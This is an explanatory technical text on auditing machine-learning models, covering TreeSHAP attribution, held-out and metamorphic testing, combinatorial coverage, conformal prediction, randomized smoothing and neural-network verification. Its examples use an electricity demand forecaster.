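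TreeSHAP reads the tree's structure to avoid doubling the work with each added feature. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents it as a way to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time per tree for one variant as proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For a tree with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is 2,304 steps, up to a constant factor. The newer Linear TreeShap, described in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), takes time proportional to leaves times depth, or 384 steps for the same tree, again up to a constant factor.

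The speed can have a drawback. Users usually average over background records instead of using a single baseline day, so they must decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. Suppose the tree's training data, which also serve as the background, contain 40 cold weekends, 10 hot weekends, 10 cold weekdays and 40 hot weekdays. The average forecast is 114 megawatts, which leaves 16 megawatts to divide among the features for a hot weekday.

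| Method | Heat | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with all combinations, or interventional TreeSHAP | 13 | 3 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about heat first | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that asks about the day first | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 10 | 6 |

The two trees in the middle rows make identical forecasts. When path-dependent TreeSHAP reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training records that went that way. Suppose the day is known to be hot, but not whether it is a weekend or a weekday. The heat-first tree splits on the type of day within the hot branch, where 10 records were weekends and 40 were weekdays, so the estimate is 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 130 = 128. The day-first tree splits on the type of day at the top, where the records divide evenly, so the estimate is 0.5 × 120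 + 0.5 × 130 = 125. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore fails the replacement test, because its estimates differ between trees that make the same forecasts.

The methods disagree because hot days in these records are mostly weekdays. If the records held 25 days of each type, heat and weekday would be independent and every row would show 13.75 and 3.75. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that with correlated features the path-dependent error can persist however much data the user supplies. Filom and colleagues built two trees that compute the same function and score almost equally on the criteria that training programs use to choose questions. For at least 27 percent of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked a different feature as most important in one tree than in the other.

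Interventional TreeSHAP fills in unknown features with values from the background records, as KernelSHAP does, so its result depends only on those records and the function the model computes. That result is model-agnostic, even though the program works only on tree models. The replacement test classifies the verdict, regardless of how many kinds of model the program can handle.

None of the four rows is simply the right one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages (the average forecast on hot days, for instance), which gives the last row, and KernelSHAP reaches that result only when features are independent. But Filom and colleagues point out that conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses, because it is correlated with one the model does use. A report that gives attributions without naming the method and the background data omits most of what a reader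 needs to interpret them.

### What attributions can support

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It concerns methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. A linear method treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of single-feature effects. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues), which averages the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

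Suppose two models have temperature as their only input. Both forecast 1,200 megawatts at 30 degrees and average 1,100 over the background records. Any complete attribution method therefore assigns 100 megawatts to temperature in both models. But one model's forecast rises by 20 megawatts with each further degree, while the other's falls by 20. An operator therefore cannot use the attribution to work out what will happen if the day turns out hotter than expected.

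The proof generalizes this by altering a model far from the input of interest, where background records lie. These changes can give the attribution any desired value, whatever the model does near the input. The theorem therefore holds for continuous inputs and flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, but not for the four-cell tree. It limits any rule that uses only the attribution to tell rising models from falling ones. If the rule correctly classifies every falling model with probability at least 0.9, it cannot guarantee a probability above 0.1 for rising models, which is no better than a biased coin.

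Attribution methods can also fail on ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature, and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. They recommend querying the model directly, which for the operator means getting its forecasts at 29 and 31 degrees.

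This remedy is model-agnostic, and the theorem covers Integrated Gradients, which normally needs white-box access, so the result does not favor either kind of check. Bilodeau and colleagues show that methods with two particular properties cannot support certain inferences, and that the plain gradient, which is not complete, does support them for small enough changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) overstates this result by describing it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

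*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the trouble arises even with very simple functions that have a single group of correlated features, and offers a positive result for attributions to groups of features. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation narrows down what a model might do on other inputs. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree's depth is capped at a small enough value. Depth is part of the model's structure, so an auditor who knows it can draw conclusions from SHAP values that the values alone would not support.

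### Borderline cases

Some methods need gradients but no particular architecture. Software usually computes a gradient by working backward through the layers, which requires white-box access. But the gradient is a property of the function, so a checker who can only query the model can approximate it by raising the temperature by a hundredth of a degree and measuring how much the forecast changes. Gradient methods therefore pass the replacement test on smooth models, but they can fail it at kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. Many networks use ReLU, a function that returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and common software sets its slope at zero to 0. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals *x*, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the software computes 0 at x = 0.

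Before applying the replacement test to a check that uses confidence scores, the checker must decide whether those scores count as output. Suppose two models warn of an overload whenever they put its probability above 0.5, and for tomorrow one gives 0.51 and the other 0.97. Both issue the same warning, but a check that rejects warnings below 0.6 accepts only the second. The check passes the replacement test if the output is the score and fails if the output is the warning. This matters for conformal prediction, for example, which often uses such scores to produce sets of answers with a stated hit rate. The same question arises for access, since Casper and colleagues count the probabilities behind a language model's words as grey-box information.

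A surrogate is a simple model that a checker fits to a black box's outputs and then inspects in place of the black box. Inspecting the surrogate is a model-specific step, but the procedure as a whole is model-agnostic because it uses only queries to the black box. With the same queries and fitting procedure, an equivalent model would produce the same result. The procedure's weakness is that the surrogate only approximates the black box. A surrogate tree that stays within 1 percent of the forecaster on 355 days of the year could be badly wrong on the ten hottest. Liu and colleagues warn that this extra approximation adds its own difficulties, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the lack of uncertainty measures for surrogate findings as an open problem.

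Some model-agnostic methods certify a modified version of the model. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common answer, and certifies that no change to the input below a certain size would alter that answer. It is model-agnostic because it only needs to query the classifier. The certificate covers only this smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original has no certificate for it. The original's accuracy figures also don't carry over to the smoothed version, because the two compute different functions.

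### Portability, cost, strength and retraining

A model-agnostic check is easy to reuse across products. A utility with six bids can run the same held-out year of data through every bidder's model, even if a vendor discloses only the model's outputs, while TreeSHAP could analyze only the tree-based models. A test on 365 days takes 365 queries per bid, but questions about combinations of features can take millions. A program that uses the model's structure saves the most computation on those questions.

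Reading a model can also support a stronger conclusion. The highest number at any leaf of the small tree is 130, which proves that the tree never forecasts more than 130. With queries alone, a checker can prove this only by trying every combination of inputs, which is easy when there are four combinations but infeasible for a forecaster with 20 continuous features. Researchers in neural-network verification look for similar proofs, which take much more effort. But a verdict based on structure can also depend on something that doesn't affect behavior, as the order of the questions in a tree didn't affect its forecasts.

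The replacement test matters in practice when a vendor rewrites the software without changing the function, for instance by converting a decision tree into faster code. A model-agnostic verdict remains valid if someone confirms that the outputs match, since rounding can alter them. A model-specific verdict may no longer hold, so the checker has to examine the model again.

Retraining changes the model's function, so the results of either kind of check may not hold for the new model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the deployed model among the reasons robustness evidence goes out of date. The utility can at least repeat a model-agnostic check unchanged, even if the vendor has moved from trees to a network, and compare the new result with the old one. But it needs to know that the model has changed. Dehghantanha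 and Homayoun point out that providers sometimes update a model without notice, and a customer with black-box access may be unable to verify the version.

Explanations can change even when accuracy stays the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated features have equal effects, for every model that ranks one feature higher, an equally accurate model ranks the other higher. In its experiments, the order flipped in close to 50 percent of cases, and conditional SHAP values did no better. If the forecaster uses temperatures from two nearby weather stations, retraining it could change which station is ranked as the main reason for the same forecast.

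## Checks that work on any model

A buyer that can only query a model still has several ways to check it. Each depends on assumptions about the data or the world that the check can't confirm.

### Held-out and subgroup testing

The simplest check is to run the model on data the developers did not use and count the correct answers. Suppose the utility's test lead draws 1,000 hours at random from several held-out years and counts a forecast as correct if it comes within 5 percent of actual demand. The model gets 950 right. A different 1,000 hours would have given a slightly different count, so she reports a 95 percent confidence interval. The method behind such an interval produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. For a fraction *p* correct out of *n*, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

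[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 950 of 1,000, this gives 93.5 to 96.2 percent.

Subgroup testing repeats the calculation on part of the data. Forty of the hours fell on days above 32 degrees, and the model got 36 of them right, or 90 percent, with an interval of 77 to 96 percent. The interval includes 95 percent, so the test doesn't show that the model is worse in hot weather, but it also doesn't rule out a rate of 77 percent, which the utility could not accept. With 360 correct out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 87 to 93 percent, which would show that the model is worse in hot weather. A random sample would need about 10,000 hours to include 400 hot ones, so it takes less work to sample the hot hours separately.

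The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small groups. After a perfect score it has zero width, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used the Wilson interval for a perfect score. Two annotators judged that 300 out of 300 altered questions had kept their meaning, and the interval's lower limit was 98.7 percent.

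The formula assumes independent cases. Wan and Wang had 1,500 questions but only 1,065 images, so they calculated the intervals for their main results by resampling images rather than questions. Similarly, if the utility's 40 hot hours come from four days, they may provide little more information than four independent cases, because a forecast that is wrong at 4 p.m. is probably wrong at 5 p.m. too.

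Testing many subgroups also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent subgroups, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one 95 percent interval misses the true rate. A common correction widens every interval by dividing the permitted 5 percent error among the comparisons, which is why Wan and Wang also report 98.75 percent intervals for a set of four. No correction helps with the main weakness of held-out testing. The intervals account for sampling error but not for new conditions, such as a summer hotter than any in the records.

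### Metamorphic testing

Held-out testing requires knowing the correct outputs. The utility's meters provide these only for weather that occurred, so they can't show what demand would have been at 36 degrees on a day that reached 34. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 paper by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, proposed a way to avoid this problem by checking whether a model's outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other.

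A metamorphic relation is a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. For the forecaster, one relation could be that hotter summer weather must not lower predicted demand for cooling. The tester takes an existing input, say a July Tuesday at 34 degrees, and gets a forecast of 1,240 megawatts. She then raises the temperature to 36 degrees, changes nothing else, and gets 1,215. The two forecasts violate the relation, so at least one must be wrong, even though she doesn't know the right number for either. She can use the same relation to create a test from each day in the records.

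The method assumes that the relation is true, and choosing a true relation takes knowledge of the field. *Bridging AI and Energy Forecasting* (2023) shows that demand responds to temperature differently from month to month. In January, two extra degrees reduce the need for heating, so a tester who applied the summer relation all year would report faults in correct forecasts. The main weakness is that a model can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. A program that always forecasts 1,000 megawatts satisfies the summer relation because it never lowers its forecast in hotter weather.

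Metamorphic tests find faults that ordinary validation misses. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 metamorphic relations to a forecasting application already in use and found eight issues, although the application had passed the usual training and validation. The relations also caught 29 of the 44 bugs that the researchers planted in a reference version.

Metamorphic testing suits language models because a question or a request for a summary can have many acceptable answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. Under one relation, paraphrasing the input should not change the answer. GPT-4 correctly answered that one sentence neither followed from another nor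 contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did follow. On average, the models violated the relations in 18 percent of tests, with rates from 0 to 80 percent for individual relations. The 80 percent rate was for a relation in which swapping two words, such as parent and child, should reverse the relationship the model reports between them.

The researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 60 percent were real faults. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning and two differently worded answers can both be right. The software also has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score for this and chose its cutoffs to keep 75 percent of the true faults in a trial sample, accepting that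 some real faults would go unreported.

These false alarms matter less if a team compares violation rates over time. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model, its instructions or its use changes. If the violation rate jumps from 18 to 25 percent on the same inputs, something has probably changed, even if a third of the violations are always spurious. Random variation can also cause violations, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test to separate such noise from a real change in behavior. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys newer work that extends metamorphic relations to other uses of language models, covering hallucination,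 fairness, document search and autonomous agents.

### Combinatorial coverage

A held-out set of 10,000 hours may still contain no hot public holiday. Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps by counting the combinations of conditions that appear in the data. Suppose the utility describes each hour by ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is hot, whether it is a holiday and whether the wind is strong. There are 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has four possible combinations of values (hot holiday, hot working day and so on), which makes 180 combinations. If the test data contain 162 of them, two-way coverage is 162/180, or 90 percent.

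Testing every combination of the ten factors would take 1,024 tests, but six are enough to cover all 180 pairs of on/off settings. In one test, every factor is off. In the other five, each factor is on in a different set of three tests, and there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so both factors are on together at least once. Each set also contains a test that the other lacks, so each factor is on at least once while the other is off. Software testers call this a covering array. It is useful if most failures come from interactions among only a few factors, which *TestifAI* (2026) gives as the underlying assumption.

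Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate coverage with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

These contain 10 of the 12 possible value pairs, so coverage is 83 percent. None of the four animals has hair without giving birth to live young, so a platypus would be new to a model trained on them. NIST also uses a stricter measure, "simple" coverage, which counts a pair of factors only if all its value pairs appear. By that measure, coverage is one out of three, because only hair and habitat appear in every combination.

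Engineers can also compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and NIST, define the difference between them as the share of the combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other. Lanus and Freeman report that a classifier trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but one trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered a larger share of the southern combinations than the southern images did of the northern ones.

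In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) examined whether such gaps predict failures. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a 25-cell map that groups similar images. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one pair of its factor values never appeared together in the training data.

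| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |

The network was less accurate on uncovered images at every rotation angle tested, up to 90 degrees. But at 30 degrees, about 93 percent of its mistakes were on covered images, because there were far more of them. A coverage gap therefore identified riskier images but did not account for most failures. The result also depended on the choice of factors. Coverage and error no longer correlated when the researchers left out map position, the only factor that changes much with rotation. The total share of new combinations in the rotated images did not track accuracy either, staying between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent.

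The main weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the right factors, and may learn which ones were right only after the failures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that the usefulness of coverage has depended heavily on the dataset. Basic coverage also ignores frequency. A single hot holiday in the training data is enough for that combination to count as covered, but a model can't learn much from one example. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often combinations occur and found that an uneven mix sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and that adding data did not always help.

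In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues also used covering arrays to choose tests, this time for a language model. They reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six are enough to put any three of the answers in every possible sequence. The researchers first identified the questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, changed its answer under any of the 23 alternative orders. Testing only the six orders found between 78 and 100 percent of those questions in each of four subjects. They did not compare this with six orders chosen at random. The model also sometimes changed its answer when the order stayed the same, so some of its apparent sensitivity to order was noise.

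In a harder comparison, Wan and Wang combined changes to an image, such as blur, with changes to the question, such as typing errors, in 400 ways. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on more than a quarter of the questions where they had passed every test with only one change. With 25 tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found 53 to 57 percent of these vulnerable questions, against 43 to 44 percent for random selection. Starting with the strongest changes found 65 to 68 percent, and using an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80 percent. The failures depended on the type and strength of both changes, and covering every pair of values doesn't guarantee that a test will include the right four together. A buyer with records from earlier models should therefore use those records to decide what to test first.

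### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range with a stated hit rate. The utility records the size of the model's error on each of 99 days that the vendor did not use in training. For a 90 percent target, it ranks the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if the result is a fraction. If that error is 45 megawatts, a forecast of 1,240 megawatts becomes a range of 1,195 to 1,285.

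The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration days and the new day is equally probable. Independent draws under unchanging conditions satisfy this assumption. The new day's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is among the 90 smallest and therefore no larger than 45 megawatts. As *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out, the guarantee doesn't require a correct model, but it doesn't ensure a narrow range either. A poor forecasting model might need a range 500 megawatts wide.

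The 90 percent is an average over both the new day and the draw of the calibration days, so the ranges from any one set of 99 days may be right more or less often than that. If the days are independent, the true hit rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky utility could have ranges that are right only 86 percent of the time. More calibration days reduce this variation.

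The guarantee also does not apply separately to hot days. Suppose the ranges contain actual demand on 95 percent of ordinary days but only 45 percent of hot days, and one day in ten is hot. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent, as promised, but the ranges miss actual demand on most hot days, which is when the utility needs them. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem in generated text. When the standard method was calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together, it reached its overall target but did not closely match it within each category.

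One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes for categories of answers. The utility would then need at least nine hot days, since with eight the required rank is nine and the range becomes infinite. With exactly nine, the largest error sets the width. Calibrating by group doesn't fix the main weakness, that exchangeability often fails over time. A new factory or an unusual heat wave makes the next day unlike the calibration days, and the stated hit rate no longer holds. The utility can also break exchangeability by dropping calibration days on which the model did badly, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* warns against.

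For a model that chooses among labels, the result is a set of labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets several labels as uncertainty, a single label as a confident prediction, and an empty set as an input too unusual to classify. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to the next word or part of a word in a text. It scores how unusual each candidate would be and keeps all those below a cutoff set from the calibration data.

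The guarantee holds for any fixed score, including one computed from a network's internal values, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*. A check that uses such a score is model-specific because two networks with the same outputs could produce different sets, even though both would have the same guaranteed hit rate.

### Randomized smoothing

Conformal prediction allows a certain share of misses. Randomized smoothing instead tries to guarantee that a smoothed version of the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a certain distance of an input. Suppose the original classifier predicts whether there will be an overload from tomorrow's temperature and recent demand, each measured in standard deviations. The checker makes thousands of copies of these two inputs, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to both values in each copy, and runs the original classifier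 on every copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common result.

She then uses the counts to calculate a lower bound, *p*, on the probability of the winning answer. If *p* is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

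The proof finds the worst possible classifier. Moving the input by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability *p*, the one that loses the most support has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Its probability drops from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the fraction of the bell curve below a given point. At d = 0.64 this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or one half, and the answer could change. Because the bound covers the worst case, the checker doesn't need to know how her classifier works.

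The radius limits the combined change in the inputs. If both inputs are off by 0.4, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57, which the certificate covers. If both are off by 0.5, the distance is 0.71, which it doesn't cover. If a weather feed sends 95 degrees instead of 35, the error is far outside the radius. Owotogbe and colleagues note more generally that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to others. The formula also needs numerical inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to the words of a prompt.

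More noise does not always give a larger radius. If raising σ to 1 reduces *p* from 0.9 to 0.7, because the noisy copies no longer resemble the original day, the radius falls to 0.52. The radius grows slowly with more queries. If every noisy copy gives the same answer and the checker wants 99.9 percent confidence in her bound, 1,000 copies give a radius of about 1.2 at σ = 0.5, and 100,000 copies give about 1.9. Because the bound comes from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

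The main weakness is practical. On a particular day, the original classifier may give the all-clear while 90 percent of the noisy copies produce a warning. The certificate then applies to the warning, which is the smoothed classifier's output. A utility that wants to rely on the certificate must therefore run the smoothed classifier in the control room, with thousands of queries for each decision.

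### Causal robustness ratings

A buyer choosing among several models may want to rank them by how much irrelevant changes affect each one. Lakkaraju's dissertation, *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (2026), proposes a way to do this that only requires querying the models. He has applied it to sentiment analysis, forecasting, chatbots and other tasks. The user states a hypothesis, for example that an applicant's gender affects a model's estimates of credit risk. The method then measures this effect for each model and for two baselines, one that answers at random and one that is deliberately biased, and ranks them all.

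Lakkaraju uses a t-test to check whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. He repeats the test at confidence levels of 95, 75 and 60 percent and adds 1, 0.8 and 0.6 points respectively to the model's score for each significant difference, so lower scores are better. A model whose estimates for men and women differ significantly at all three levels scores 2.4.

Another measure estimates how far a third factor distorts an apparent effect. Suppose the utility's logs show an average forecast error of 46 megawatts when a temperature reading is missing and 26 when it isn't. The missing reading seems to add 20 megawatts. But 80 percent of the missing readings came on hot days, against 20 percent of the complete ones, and hot days are harder to forecast even with a complete reading. If the difference falls to 2 megawatts when the utility compares hot days with hot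 days and ordinary days with ordinary days, the other 18 come from the heat. This adjustment assumes that the user has identified every such factor. If a tester can query the model, it is safer to run each day twice, with and without the reading.

The scoring rule also penalizes models for differences that arise by chance. When no difference exists, a t-test at the 60 percent confidence level still reports one 40 percent of the time. A model that treats two groups identically would therefore score 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.49 on average. In one of Lakkaraju's sample ratings, the random baseline came second with a score of 1.6, behind a logistic model with 0 and ahead of a random forest (a large set of decision trees) with 3.9. When the hypothesis concerned a different attribute, the random forest came first. The ranks are also relative to the models the user includes, so even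 the top-ranked model may react more strongly to a missing reading than the utility can tolerate.

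## Checks built for one kind of model

Someone who can read a model's weights can sometimes prove that it has no fault of a certain kind, whereas tests can only fail to find one. The best-developed way to do this is neural-network verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network *f*, a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs Y, and tries to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

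For the utility's demand forecaster, X might contain every combination of temperature between 30 and 35 degrees and recent demand between 1,000 and 1,200 megawatts, and Y every forecast between 1,100 and 1,400 megawatts. For an image classifier, X usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y contains only the photograph's correct label. Researchers call this property local robustness. In both cases, X contains far more inputs than anyone could test.

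### A spike that random tests miss

Many verifiers specialize in networks made of ReLU units. The graph of a ReLU is flat up to a kink at zero and then rises in a straight line, so the graph of a network of such units also consists of straight pieces. This one has three units and a single input between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)]

For inputs up to 0.500, all three units return zero. Between 0.500 and 0.501, only the first is active, and the output climbs from 0 to 1. The second unit then switches on with twice the weight and brings the output back to 0 at 0.502. Beyond 0.502, the three terms cancel. The output is therefore zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.002.

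Suppose the output must never exceed 0.5. A tester who tries 100 random inputs has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of seeing no violation, because only the upper half of the spike exceeds the limit. An engineer who can read the formula can split the range at the three kinks. Each piece is a straight line, which is always highest at one of its ends, so the engineer only needs to evaluate the network at 0, 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 1. The output at 0.501 is 1, which exceeds the limit. If all five outputs had been below 0.5, they would have proved that the network never exceeds it.

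Random testing could also find this spike, since about 1,500 tests would have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. But if a network has ten inputs and a spike that is 0.002 wide in each of them, a random test has about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of hitting it. The engineer's method gets harder too, because each unit can be on or off, so a large network can have an enormous number of pieces. Verification algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid examining every piece.

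### An exact encoding

One approach turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Utilities solve such programs to decide which power plants to run. Suppose a unit's input *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduce a variable *a* that must be 0 or 1, and require the unit's output *y* to satisfy

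y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When *a* is 1, the second and fourth constraints force *y* to equal *z*, and the first requires that *z* not be negative. When *a* is 0, the first and third force *y* to be zero, and the second requires that *z* not be positive. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and a solver can use them to search for the network's highest possible output. For the spike network, the solver needs three binary variables and finds a maximum of 1 at x = 0.501.

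Some units don't need a binary variable. If a unit's input stays positive throughout X, the unit passes its input on, and if the input stays negative, the unit always returns zero. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. Most units tend to be stable when X is small, which helped the team verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found a misclassified variant for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

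Unstable units make verification difficult because just 30 of them can have about a billion on/off combinations. The verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), an early exact verifier could take a few hours to check a network of 300 hidden units around a single data point. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that even powerful commercial solvers still generally fail to produce accurate bounds when there are hundreds of unstable units.

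### Faster bounds that can fail

The encoding already needs the limits *l* and *u* for each unit. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) gets them by interval propagation, which can also serve as a quick verifier in its own right. It starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds *b*, its lower limit is

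l_new = W⁺ l + W⁻ u + b

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight produces its smallest result from the low end of the range, and a negative weight from the high end. The upper limit swaps *l* and *u*.

This takes very little time but can give very loose ranges. In the spike network, the three ReLUs have minimum outputs of zero and maximum outputs of 0.500, 0.499 and 0.498. The calculated upper limit on the network's output is 1000 × (0.500 − 0 + 0.498) = 998, although the true maximum is 1. The limit is too high because the calculation combines the first and third units' values at x = 1 with the second unit's value at x = 0, even though all three units always receive the same x.

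CROWN, a family of methods based on linear bounds, keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the output, the method replaces each unit with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only the network's inputs remain. In the spike network, the upper lines for the first and third units are 0.500x and 0.498x. The second unit has a negative weight, so an upper bound on the output needs its lower line, λ(x − 0.501). The result is

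f(x) ≤ 1000 × [0.998x − 2λ(x − 0.501)]

Setting λ = 0 is the usual choice when a unit's range lies mostly below zero, but it lets the right-hand side reach 998 at *x* = 1, which is no better than interval propagation. With λ = 0.499, the right-hand side no longer depends on *x*, and the bound is 500. α-CROWN, a version of this method, searches for such slopes automatically, adjusting them in small steps that each tighten the bound.

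A bound of 500 is still of little use for a network whose output never exceeds 1. If the user sets a limit of 2, all three methods return "unknown", even though the network stays within it. The methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and try again on each part. For example, it can split the spike network at 0.501, where the second unit switches on. To the left of the split, the second and third units are always off and only the first is unstable. To the right, the first two are always on and only the third is unstable. Linear bounds now give a maximum of exactly 1 on each side, down from 500 before the split, which proves that the output stays below 2. If the limit is 0.5 instead, the verifier can evaluate the network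 at 0.501, where the bound is highest, and return that input as a counterexample.

Branch and bound repeats this until it has proved the property on every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. β-CROWN includes the on/off choices when it calculates the linear bounds, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of parts at once.

| Method | Treatment of an unstable unit | Upper bound for the spike network | Possible answers |
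|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | A range of values | 998 | Proof or "unknown" |
| CROWN | Two fixed lines | 998 | Proof or "unknown" |
| α-CROWN | Two lines, with an adjustable lower slope | 500 | Proof or "unknown" |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | Separate on and off cases | 1 | Proof or counterexample, given enough time |
| Mixed-integer program | Exact, with a binary variable | 1 | Proof or counterexample, given enough time |

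The last two methods can also end without an answer if they have a time limit. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. The proofs also apply to the network as a mathematical function. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that they may not hold for the deployed network, where results depend on rounding and the order of operations.

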